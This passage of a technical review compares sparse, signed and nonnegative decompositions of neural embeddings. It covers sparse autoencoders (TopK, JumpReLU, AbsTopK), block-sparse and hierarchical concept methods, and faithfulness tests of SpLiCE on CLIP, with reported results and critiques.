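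The choice of R determines the activation function:

- If R is the sum of the weights, each weight is u − λ, or zero if that is negative, just as for a single atom in SpLiCE. This is ReLU with a shift.
- If R is the number of nonzero weights, keeping a weight at u costs λ and setting it to zero costs ½u². The weight therefore stays only if u is at least √(2λ). This is JumpReLU, which doesn't shrink the weights it keeps.
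- If at most k weights may be nonzero, the best choice is to keep the k largest positive scores. This is TopK.

All three functions turn negative scores into zero, whatever their magnitude, because the problems they solve allow only nonnegative weights. Zhu and colleagues drop this condition from the third problem and get AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores furthest from zero, with their signs. A made-up example with four atoms shows the difference.

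| Function | Weights for the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8 |
|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.08 | 0.82, 0.42, 0.22, 0 |
| JumpReLU, λ = 0.08 | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | 0.9, 0, 0, −0.8 |

### Splitting an axis into two atoms

Suppose a language model represents gender along one direction d, so that embeddings of words for men contain a positive multiple of d and embeddings of words for women contain a negative multiple. A single atom d can represent both if its weight can be negative, but only the words for men if its weight must be nonnegative. Zhu and colleagues argue that the autoencoder must then learn a second atom pointing the opposite way, or fail to represent the negative side of the axis.

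Learning a second atom costs less than it may seem. Any signed code can become a nonnegative one if the dictionary also contains the opposite of each atom, since

0.4a − 0.3b = 0.4a + 0.3(−b).

Nonnegativity requires a dictionary up to twice as large, because an axis used in both directions needs a separate atom for each. The reconstruction and the number of active atoms for each input stay the same. Losing one direction is worse, because the reconstruction then lacks something that the embedding contains.

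To test whether signed weights help in practice, Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The dictionaries had 16 times as many atoms as the embeddings had dimensions. TopK and AbsTopK kept between 51 and 256 atoms active, which is far too many to read comfortably. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels they tried. In one example, the same atom had a positive weight for "man" and a negative weight for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

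They also ran six tests of how the atoms can be used. The table shows scores averaged over the eight combinations of model and layer, and higher is always better.

| Test | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Disturbing one concept without others | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Removing knowledge from the model | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Keeping related features separate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
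| Separating facts (RAVEL) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Detecting given concepts (sparse probing) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In the first test, a classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. The researchers set selected atoms to zero and measure how much this improves the classifier on a balanced set of people. In the second test, they also set atoms to zero, and check whether this affects a classifier for one concept without affecting classifiers for other concepts.

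AbsTopK scored highest on these two tests for every model and layer. On the other four tests, its average lead over the next best method was only 0.01 or 0.02. It won 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied one and lost seven. Zhu and colleagues' claim that it outperforms the other two methods across the entire suite is true of the averages but not of every model and layer.

They then used the autoencoders to steer Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B towards safer answers. At layer 18 of Qwen, TopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 78.2, and AbsTopK raised it to 81.3. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.2 with TopK and to 75.9 with AbsTopK. Across the four layers tested, AbsTopK did about as well as difference-in-means, a method that finds a single direction by comparing labelled examples of a concept.

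These results favour signed weights, but every method in the comparison had the same number of atoms. AbsTopK can use each atom in two directions, so its dictionary has up to twice the capacity. Giving TopK twice as many atoms could show how much of AbsTopK's lead comes from this extra capacity.

### A conflicting result

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also compared TopK with AbsTopK and found that AbsTopK gave worse reconstruction. They trained both methods with the same procedure on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, using 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active. They ran the downstream tests only on Pythia-160M.

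| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | lower |
| Reconstruction error, DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | lower |
| Language-model loss with reconstructed activations | 3.974 | 4.004 | lower |
| Detecting given concepts | 0.909 | 0.906 | higher |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.381 | 0.330 | higher |
| Disturbing one concept without others | 0.043 | 0.031 | higher |

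Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain why their reconstruction results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Allowing signed weights never worsens the best possible fit for a given dictionary and number of active atoms, so the higher error of AbsTopK must come from the dictionary it learned or from how its encoder chooses weights.

The encoder seems to matter. Nelson and colleagues built another signed autoencoder that refines its weights in five steps and penalises overlap between atoms. Its reconstruction error was lower than TopK's on both Pythia-160M (0.148) and DINOv2 (0.191). But they did not give TopK the same encoder, so the comparison doesn't show whether signed weights contributed to the improvement.

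On artificial data, where the true weights were positive and negative equally often, AbsTopK had an error of 0.318 and TopK 0.447. Signed atoms thus help when concepts have two poles. Perhaps they didn't help with the real models because most concepts there have only one pole, though the training problems could also hide a benefit.

AbsTopK had a clearer advantage in stability. Nelson and colleagues trained each autoencoder several times and matched the atoms from different runs. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms was 0.873 for AbsTopK and 0.813 for TopK on Pythia-160M, and 0.862 and 0.836 on DINOv2. They regard pairs of opposite atoms in TopK dictionaries as an obstacle to stability, because such pairs have the greatest possible coherence. But coherence is computed from the absolute value of the similarity. With nonnegative weights, two exactly opposite atoms represent different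 content, and the sparsest code never uses both.

The results on removing spurious correlations are the hardest to reconcile. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the test favours TopK because it sets atoms to zero, which in TopK clearly means that a concept is absent. For gender, however, one might expect the test to favour AbsTopK, since setting one signed atom to zero removes both poles, while TopK may need two atoms to do the same. AbsTopK did better in one study and worse in the other, so there is not yet good evidence that nonnegativity limits sparse autoencoders.

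### Reading an atom with two meanings

Defenders of nonnegativity can also argue that splitting an axis in two makes the code easier to read. A reader can understand "woman 0.3" by itself, but has to know which sign stands for women to understand "gender −0.3". That choice of sign is arbitrary, because reversing both the atom and its weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

A learned atom with two poles also needs two labels, which may be unrelated. An autoencoder could use fewer atoms by putting two unrelated concepts that rarely occur together at opposite ends of one atom. The atom for "man" and "woman" shows that a sensible pair can emerge, but not how common such pairs are. The six tests don't measure this either, since they cover only prediction and control. Zhu and colleagues left out the usual automated test of whether atoms are interpretable because they doubted its reliability.

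Separate atoms have another advantage when both poles are present. If a picture shows something hot next to something cold, the two would cancel on a single signed axis and leave a weight near zero, as in a picture where temperature plays no part. No decomposition could recover the two concepts if the embedding itself stored only that axis, but SpLiCE's antonym test showed that antonyms in CLIP are not opposite vectors. Two vectors of equal length with the average similarity of 0.14 share a component that makes up 57 percent of their squared length, and are opposite only in the remaining 43 percent. The shared component remains when both concepts are present, so a nonnegative code can represent the picture as some "hot" plus some "cold". A signed code would need one atom for the shared component and another for the axis, even to describe something that is only hot.

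AbsTopK therefore gives up nonnegativity and keeps the limit on active atoms. It seems most useful for steering a model along an axis such as sentiment. Separate atoms for the two poles seem better for describing an image in words, because they should be easier to read, but this has not been tested.

### Concepts that fill several dimensions

A hue is a point on a circle, and locating it takes two coordinates. Suppose an embedding represents the hue at angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). If a code can use only one atom per hue, each atom fits only the hues close to its direction. It would take 23 evenly spaced atoms to give every hue a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with one of them.

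Three evenly spaced atoms can represent every hue exactly with nonnegative weights if a code may use two of them at once. But different hues then use different pairs of atoms, and the code doesn't indicate that the atoms belong to the same concept. The same problem arises for poses and lighting directions.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers for such concepts. These divide the dictionary into blocks of b atoms and count active blocks instead of active atoms. In the notation used so far, they look for the code that minimises

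½‖z − Cw‖² + λ × (number of blocks with a nonzero weight).

Once a block is active, all its weights can be nonzero without increasing the sparsity penalty, and they can be positive or negative. One block of two perpendicular atoms is enough to represent hue.

This penalty follows from a statistical model. Each concept is absent with a fixed probability, and otherwise contributes a point chosen uniformly from a ball in its own small subspace. The embedding is the sum of these contributions plus random noise. For a known dictionary, the most probable code minimises the formula above, and λ is larger when concepts are rarer or the noise is stronger.

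Finding this code exactly is too slow in general, so Fel and colleagues train three approximations. All three select blocks by length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a block). The first keeps the k longest blocks, much as AbsTopK keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values. The second does the same but requires the atoms within each block to be perpendicular to one another. The third subtracts a fixed amount from every block's length and removes blocks whose length would fall below zero.

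Nonnegative weights would confine a block to a cone, so a block of two perpendicular atoms could not represent three quarters of the hues. But the length of a block is never negative, and Fel and colleagues read it as the strength of the concept. The amount of a concept is therefore still nonnegative, and signs only help to locate the concept within its block.

One test used artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes such as circles, spheres and single directions. It measured how much of each shape's variance the best matching block or atom could reproduce. The three block-based versions reached 93 to 97 percent, while a TopK autoencoder reached about 53 percent. Much of this gap follows from the test itself. A single direction can capture at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle, so a TopK autoencoder scores badly even if several of its atoms together reproduce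 the circle well. The test therefore shows that blocks keep a concept in one place, but it doesn't show that ordinary atoms fail to represent the concept together.

A fairer comparison uses description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an embedding at a given accuracy. This includes the bits for naming the active blocks, for their weights, for the remaining error and for a share of the dictionary. Blocks save bits mainly on the names. For example, choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while choosing 12 individual atoms out of 3,000 takes about 110. Larger blocks aren't always better, because they have more weights to transmit. On DINOv3, a newer image model, blocks of two to four atoms gave shorter descriptions than single atoms or larger blocks. When blocks could have 16 atoms, they effectively used about three dimensions on average.

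Some blocks corresponded to recognisable concepts. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a single block covered curves of all orientations, whereas earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to a narrow range of them. For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional objects, including a rabbit and a teapot, while moving the sun around them. The length of one block followed the brightness of every object, and another block tracked the shadows.

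A description that uses blocks doesn't fit in a list of words. The length of a block can be read like an ordinary weight, but the position within the block has no name, and the individual weights mean little because one can rotate the block's axes freely. Fel and colleagues instead find the directions in which a block's contributions vary most and display the first three as red, green and blue on the image. A reader can see which parts of the image are alike but has to work out from examples what the colours mean.

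Block counts also understate how many weights a reader has to interpret. Ten blocks of three atoms contain 30 weights, so comparing them with ten single atoms favors the blocks. This affects one DINOv3 result, in which maps of active concepts were about five times smoother with 64 blocks of four atoms than with 64 single atoms.

A vocabulary of words is a cruder alternative to blocks. "Red", "orange" and "yellow" name parts of the colour circle, and a nonnegative code can combine neighbouring ones. Such a code loses the exact hue and the connection between the words, but anyone can read it. Blocks seem more worthwhile for attributes that lack such words, like the angle of the light. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly.

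### Concepts in a hierarchy

Sparsity causes a different problem when one concept includes another. The code for a picture of a retriever can include "retriever" but leave out "dog" and "animal", just as a code can include "lemon" but leave out "yellow". A search of the codes for animals then misses the picture. Codes can also mix incompatible branches of a hierarchy, for example by describing a cat as both an animal and a vehicle.

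Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, address both problems by changing what the atoms stand for. They arrange the concepts in a tree and give each one an atom equal to its own vector minus that of its parent. Concepts at the top of the tree keep their full vectors. The atoms along a path then add up to the most specific concept:

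animal + (dog − animal) + (retriever − dog) = retriever.

All three levels now appear in the code, and each adds something new. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (1, 0.5, 0) and "retriever" is (1, 0.5, 0.25). The cosine similarity is 0.89 between "animal" and "dog" and 0.98 between "dog" and "retriever". The atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.25), which are perpendicular, so no two of them account for the same part of an embedding.

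The algorithm is a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that moves down the tree. At each step, it considers only the children of the last concept on the path, selects those whose atoms are most similar to the unexplained part of the embedding, and recomputes all weights on the path. Since an early mistake would put every later concept in the wrong branch, it keeps several candidate paths and drops those with the largest remaining error.

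Nguyen and colleagues also explain why restricting the search should help. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the atoms that belong in the code if the data contain no noise and every other atom meets one condition. When that atom is approximated as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the correct atoms, the absolute weights must add up to less than 1. The tree rules out many wrong atoms in advance, which makes this condition easier to meet, provided the search is still on the correct path.

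They tested the method on CLIP embeddings from ImageNet, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR100. It recovered the concepts on the correct path more accurately than ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit and concept bottleneck models, with similar classification accuracy. With few training images per class on ImageNet, it also classified images more accurately than the other interpretable methods. However, the measure of concept recovery favours it, because the correct answer is always a path through the tree and only one competing method, which follows the tree by nearest neighbours, is also restricted to such paths.

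The method keeps sparsity and makes it stricter, since the active atoms must form a path. It gives up nonnegativity, because the weights can have either sign and the search compares similarities by absolute value. This can create an ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues compute a parent's vector as the average of its children's vectors. If a parent below the top of the tree has exactly two children, their atoms are therefore exact opposites:

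a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2 and b − (a + b)/2 = −(a − b)/2.

Both atoms have the same absolute similarity with any embedding and leave the same error, so the search has no basis at that step for choosing the correct child. If neither child has children of its own, later steps cannot correct the choice. A classifier can still use the sign of the weight, but a reader who sees only the selected concepts may see the wrong one. Requiring nonnegative weights would remove this ambiguity.

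A single path also can't describe a photograph of a dog in a car, which needs two branches. The tree must contain the right class and arrange the concepts sensibly. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues used WordNet, an existing dictionary of word relations. For CIFAR100 they used a generated hierarchy, which they warn may contain inconsistencies. The atoms are also harder to read than single words, because they come from averaged image embeddings and represent differences between concepts. To describe the atoms, the researchers matched them with short phrases and had GPT-5 summarise the closest ones. For example, the step from "bear" to "polar bear" was described as "thick matte white fur blending with snow".

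*From Weights to Concepts* (CVPR 2026) keeps concepts consistent in a less rigid way. Its algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, looks for sparse combinations of concepts that fit together in meaning, which is a different sense of "coherent" from the coherence of a dictionary. The algorithm explains parts of CLIP itself instead of embeddings of particular images. Each attention head, one of CLIP's processing units, has a matrix that determines what it contributes to the embedding. The algorithm splits this matrix into singular vectors and describes each vector by a few concepts.

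Choosing concepts that fit together should prevent odd pairs such as "cat" and "vehicle", but it could allow or even encourage repetition, such as using three places for "animal", "dog" and "retriever", which fit together very well. In the reported tests, the descriptions were faithful to the vectors, and editing the corresponding weights could strengthen or suppress particular concepts. These tests evaluated the method as a whole, so they don't show how much the preference for related concepts contributes.

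The method keeps sparsity and adds a preference about which concepts appear together. It explains singular vectors, and nonnegativity fits these poorly because their sign is arbitrary. Reversing a left singular vector and its matching right singular vector leaves the matrix unchanged, but a nonnegative code for the reversed vector would usually contain quite different concepts. A nonnegative description would therefore need a separate list of concepts for each direction.

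## What is lost from the original embedding

A sparse, nonnegative decomposition can be easy to read and still omit much of what the embedding contains. The omitted part is the residual, z − Cw, which someone reading only the concept weights w does not see. How much this matters depends on what the residual contains and what the decomposition is used for.

### Three tests of faithfulness

One test of faithfulness measures how close the reconstruction is to the embedding, by cosine similarity or squared distance. Another replaces the embedding with the reconstruction in a task such as zero-shot classification and counts how many answers remain correct. An intervention test changes a single concept's weight and checks whether the model's output changes as the concept's name implies. For example, setting the weight for "glasses" to zero should make a classifier worse at detecting glasses without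 affecting its other predictions.

Comparing a reconstruction with the original embedding by cosine similarity can give a different result from comparing their classifier labels. Suppose embeddings have three entries and a classifier labels each one by whether it is more similar to "dog" at (1, 0, 0) or "cat" at (0, 1, 0). The reconstruction (0.6, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), but the classifier labels both "dog". It also labels the embedding (0.10, 0.09, 0.99) "dog", by a narrow margin. Swapping the first two entries of that embedding gives a vector that has a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with it but is labeled "cat".

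A code can also pass the first two tests and fail the intervention test. If the atoms were random directions labelled with English words, enough of them would reproduce the embedding and every classification, but removing the atom labelled "glasses" would have no particular effect on how the embedding represents glasses.

### SpLiCE's accuracy on tasks

Bhalla and colleagues compared the zero-shot accuracy of SpLiCE's reconstructions with that of the original embeddings, which came from the OpenCLIP version of ViT-B/32.

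| Dataset | Active atoms | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

The paper calls the loss with 20 to 35 atoms minor. That is fair for SUN397 and STL10, but on VOC 2007 the share of wrong answers roughly doubles, from 8 to 17 percent.

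With 512 atoms, SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets. But this code has as many nonzero numbers as the embedding itself, so it is no easier to read, and 512 random atoms could probably do about as well. The 1.8-point gain on CIFAR100 is larger than expected from chance if the test used the standard 10,000 images. Perhaps rebuilding an image embedding from words removes parts of it that interfere with the comparison to class names.

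Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, or probes. On CIFAR100, a probe trained on CLIP embeddings scored 0.97 on the originals and 0.96 on reconstructions from three atoms. These figures seem too high, because Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, report 87.5 percent for a linear probe on the same dataset with ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP. The 0.97 may measure something other than ordinary test accuracy, such as accuracy on the training images, so it is weak evidence that three atoms are enough.

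The tasks also differ in how much detail they need. In one test, the researchers matched photographs and captions within sets of 1,024 MSCOCO examples. Word atoms did better than random or learned atoms when the codes were very sparse. With more than 30 active atoms, a dictionary learned from images was slightly better than words at finding the photograph for a given caption.

### Why random atoms come as close as words

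SpLiCE does much worse at staying close to the original embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues found that its reconstructions often had no higher cosine similarity to them than reconstructions from 15,000 random atoms, although SpLiCE's word dictionary gave much better zero-shot accuracy.

A rough calculation shows why random atoms reconstruct embeddings so well. The cosine similarity between an embedding and a random direction in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The best of 15,000 random directions typically has a similarity of around 0.17, about four standard deviations above zero. Adding the right amount of it removes 0.17², or about 3 percent, of the squared error. If each of 20 atoms removes 3 percent of the remaining error, 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, is left, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of nearly 0.7. SpLiCE's shrunken weights would give a somewhat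 lower value, but meaningless directions can still be combined to get fairly close to any embedding.

SpLiCE selects a first word only if its inner product with the embedding exceeds λ, which was usually 0.2 to 0.3, so the first word fits the embedding better than the best random atom does. If words and random atoms nevertheless reach about the same final cosine similarity, the later words must add less than the later random atoms. This is probably because words related to the same picture point in similar directions and so account for much of the same content, while random atoms are nearly perpendicular to one another.

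How closely the reconstruction matches the original embedding is a poor test of whether the atoms are meaningful, but it measures how much of the embedding is lost. For SpLiCE, that seems to be a large part.

### What zero-shot accuracy leaves untested

Bhalla and colleagues argue that CLIP stores "noise" along with the meaning of an image. They say SpLiCE captures the meaning and leaves out the noise, so a low cosine similarity does little harm to accuracy.

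Zero-shot accuracy is only partial evidence that a reconstruction preserves the original embedding, because it depends on few of the embedding's dimensions. A classifier ranks class i above class j when z·(tᵢ − tⱼ) is positive, where tᵢ and tⱼ are the text embeddings of the two class names. With N classes, these differences span at most N − 1 dimensions. STL10 has ten classes, so its score depends on a subspace of at most nine dimensions out of 512. A reconstruction could score 0.96 and still get everything in the other 503 wrong, including what the people in a picture are doing.

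ImageNet is a harder test, since the embeddings of its thousand class names can span the whole space. Adding those names to the vocabulary also raised SpLiCE's accuracy on ImageNet. A bird's species, such as red-breasted merganser, is part of a picture's meaning, so at least some of what SpLiCE loses is not noise.

The distinction between semantic and non-semantic content is unclear. Bhalla and colleagues give lighting and camera orientation as examples of non-semantic content, yet one of their decompositions includes "macro shot" and another an atom for black and white. They present both as evidence that CLIP records perspective, lighting and colour. A decomposition can include such properties if its vocabulary has words for them.

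### Four explanations for the missing part

The idealised model behind SpLiCE guarantees an exact decomposition only if all its assumptions about images and CLIP hold. The formal proof also assumes that the embedding of a single word gives the vector of its concept. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the low cosine similarity to a failure of the assumption that CLIP ignores non-semantic content, but a failure of any other assumption would also lower it.

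| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| CLIP stores non-semantic content | The residual changes with lighting or camera angle, and a classifier trained on residuals cannot tell what the pictures show |
| The vocabulary lacks words | Adding names and longer phrases raises the cosine similarity at the same number of atoms |
| Images and texts are imperfectly aligned | The same words reconstruct captions much better than photographs, and atoms learned from images close most of the gap |
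| Concepts combine nonlinearly | Even atoms learned from images leave a large residual |

Enlarging the vocabulary from 5,000 to 10,000 words improved accuracy but not cosine similarity, so missing words probably explain more of the lost accuracy than of the low cosine similarity. Adding longer or more specialised phrases could still have a larger effect.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* offers a theorem about missing words. Suppose that the embeddings are exact sums of k true concepts, with weights Z*. The total reconstruction error from a fixed vocabulary is then at least

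σₖ(Z*) × δ,

where δ is the smallest possible distance between the true concept vectors and what the vocabulary can express, and σₖ(Z*) is the smallest singular value of the weights. If a concept matters in the images and the vocabulary cannot express it, some error is unavoidable.

The theorem has little bearing on SpLiCE, however, because it puts no limits on the weights. If 15,000 words span all 512 dimensions, as they almost certainly do, they can express any concept vector, so δ and the lower limit are both zero. SpLiCE's error arises because it can use only a few words and cannot subtract them. A concept without a name of its own might take 50 words to express, which is more than SpLiCE can use for it.

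In the linearity check, a weighted sum of two pictures' embeddings reached a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the embedding of their composite. This test uses only image embeddings, so neither missing words nor a mismatch between images and texts can account for the loss here. Concepts may combine nonlinearly, or CLIP may record the layout, the blank areas and the smaller size of the pasted pictures. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

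The value of 0.75 may also overstate how well addition works. If the check used embeddings without subtracting their average, even unrelated images would have a cosine similarity of around 0.3 with each other. The best weighted sum of two unrelated images' embeddings would then reach about 0.37. Addition does better than that, but part of its success would come from a direction that all photographs share.

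Training a classifier on the residuals alone would directly test Bhalla and colleagues' explanation. If the classifier could recognise objects, actions or relations that are missing from the code, the residuals would contain semantic information. Comparing photographs of the same scene in different lighting would show how much of the residual is non-semantic in their sense.

### Removing "glasses"

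Bhalla and colleagues ran the intervention test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and checked how well a linear probe on the SpLiCE codes and a zero-shot classifier still recognised glasses and gender.

| | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| SpLiCE, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| SpLiCE without "glasses", zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.69 |
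| Probe on SpLiCE codes | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Probe without "glasses" | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Removing the atom lowered accuracy for glasses by 19 points in the zero-shot test and 29 with the probe, compared with 1 and 4 points for gender. This is good evidence that the atom's name fits. A control that removed unrelated atoms of equal weight would make the evidence stronger, since any change to a code might disturb a hard judgement more than an easy one.

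The edit may not have removed all the information about glasses. If half of the test pictures showed glasses, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.69 would mean that other atoms still carried some of that information. The atom for a word such as "professor" could carry it if that atom often appears in the decompositions of pictures of people with glasses.

The residual is a bigger problem for using such edits to explain CLIP. The classifiers in this test were given only SpLiCE's version of each picture, without the residual. If the residual also contains information about glasses, CLIP could still detect them after the edit. One could check this by subtracting the "glasses" and "eyewear" terms from the original embedding, which leaves the residual in place, and repeating the classification. If accuracy hardly fell, the atoms would correctly describe SpLiCE's code but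 capture only a small part of how CLIP represents glasses.

### Rotating learned directions

Some methods avoid much of the loss by learning the atoms from the embeddings. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* starts from the first k directions of a singular value decomposition. These directions usually mix several themes, so the method rotates them to make the weights sparser.

Suppose two images have weights (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) on two singular vectors. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0.99, 0) and (0, −0.99), so each image needs only one axis. The method uses the varimax criterion, which selects the rotation that makes the squared weights on each axis vary as much as possible. This favours weights that are either large or close to zero.

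The rotation does not affect the reconstruction. If the singular value decomposition gives A ≈ UDVᵀ and R is the rotation, the new weights are UDR and the new atoms are VR. Multiplying them gives

(UDR)(VR)ᵀ = UDRRᵀVᵀ = UDVᵀ,

because RRᵀ is the identity matrix.

On ImageNet photographs, the Varimax reconstructions had substantially higher cosine similarity to the originals than SpLiCE's did at comparable numbers of concepts. But the two methods count concepts differently. With k = 50, the whole Varimax dictionary has 50 atoms, and an image can have a nonzero weight, positive or negative, on all of them. SpLiCE with 50 active atoms picks them for each image from 15,000. Varimax also makes many weights small without setting them to exactly zero, so someone who reads only the ten largest weights gets a less faithful description than the reported similarity suggests.

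The task results are mixed. With 50 concepts, zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.5 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the original embeddings. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, it fell from 81.2 to 78.1 percent. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, it fell from 6.2 to 3.8 percent.

The method did better in an intervention test. Removing background concepts from the Waterbirds reconstructions raised accuracy for the worst-classified group of birds from 39.0 to 60.7 percent, as expected if the labels are right. Removing location concepts from iWildCam raised accuracy to 18.8 percent, but this may only mean that the classifier named a common animal more often. Accuracy averaged across the 182 classes was only 0.6 percent, and always naming the same animal would give 0.55 percent.

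### Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also learn their atoms, and they strictly limit how many are active. Nelson and colleagues used the same autoencoders, on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, to measure closeness, task performance and the effect of interventions. The table compares TopK with their signed autoencoder iSAE-ME, which refines its weights in five steps, and with iSAE, which is the same except that it computes the weights in one step.

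| | TopK | iSAE | iSAE-ME | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.148 | lower |
| Language-model loss | 3.974 | 4.003 | 3.906 | lower |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.293 | higher |
| Disturbing one concept without others | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.044 | higher |

Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations to length one, so an error of 0.166 means that about 17 percent of the squared length is missing, and the typical cosine similarity is at least about 0.91. These losses are for a language model and do not show how well the same autoencoders would reconstruct CLIP embeddings.

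The language-model loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text when it uses reconstructed activations, rises and falls with the reconstruction error. The loss is 0.068 lower with iSAE-ME than with TopK, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 7 percent higher on average.

The autoencoder with the closest reconstruction has the lowest score for removing a spurious correlation, so a closer reconstruction evidently does not guarantee atoms that can be removed cleanly. The test may favour TopK over signed codes, but that would not explain why iSAE scored higher than iSAE-ME despite its larger error, since both use signed codes.

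Researchers often convert the loss into a share of the model's performance that the reconstruction recovers. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use

1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a)),

where L(a) is the loss with the original activations, L(â) the loss with the reconstruction and L(0) the loss when every activation is zero. If these losses were 1.0, 1.3 and 7.0, the reconstruction would recover 95 percent. This sounds better than a 30 percent increase in the loss, because a model whose activations are all zero is a very low standard.

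### When random words work as well

Allowing fewer atoms usually makes a reconstruction less close to the embedding. But a classifier that uses many concepts can be accurate even if their names mean nothing.

Suppose that embeddings have two entries and a classifier needs to recognise dogs, which correspond to the direction (1, 0). Instead of a "dog" score, it receives a score for "teapot", the inner product with (0.6, 0.8), and one for "Tuesday", the inner product with (0.8, −0.6). Since

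0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0),

the classifier can recognise dogs perfectly by adding 0.6 of the teapot score to 0.8 of the Tuesday score. An explanation in these terms would be absurd, but its accuracy would give no sign of that.

If the concept scores are s = Gz, where z is the embedding, and the matrix G has as many linearly independent rows as z has entries, then z can be recovered from s. A linear classifier can therefore do anything with the scores that it could have done with the embedding. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer concepts were enough. In those studies, random words could match concepts chosen by people or language models once there were about half as many concepts as entries in the embedding.

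Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that their names do not convey, and the final classifier learns to use it. A sparse classifier has less opportunity to do so, because when it can use only a few concepts, it helps if each one is relevant to the class. For example, if a dog classifier can use only one score, a "dog" score that exactly matches the direction it needs is more useful than a "Tuesday" score that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that direction.

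SpLiCE's comparison with random atoms fits this account, since sparsity made the difference between meaningful and meaningless atoms visible in the accuracy.

### The Number of Contributing Concepts

De Santis and colleagues propose the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) for comparing concept bottleneck models at the same level of sparsity. In such a model, each concept contributes its score times its weight to the total for a class. For each image and class, they count the fewest concepts whose absolute contributions make up a chosen share, which they set at 95 percent, of the sum of all absolute contributions. The NCC is the average of these counts over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first three make up 9.5 of 10, so the count is 3.

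An older measure, the Number of Effective Concepts, counts the nonzero weights per class in the final classifier. Limiting this number restricts the vocabulary when there are few classes. For example, a limit of five with three classes allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. A class such as "pineapple" may need more than five, since photographs show pineapples both peeled and growing in a field. NCC allows a class to use many concepts as long as each decision depends mainly on a few.

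De Santis and colleagues used the measure to test their own method, M-CBM. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the features of an existing image classifier and uses GPT-4.1 to name each atom from example images. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept by whether they show the concept, and M-CBM trains a new layer on these labels to score the concepts. A sparse linear classifier makes the final prediction. The table compares M-CBM with LF-CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model.

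| Accuracy | CUB (birds) | ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM, NCC = 5 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| M-CBM, average for NCC from 5 to 30 | 74.2% | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| LF-CBM, NCC = 5 | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| LF-CBM, average for NCC from 5 to 30 | 71.1% | 67.6% | 69.1% |

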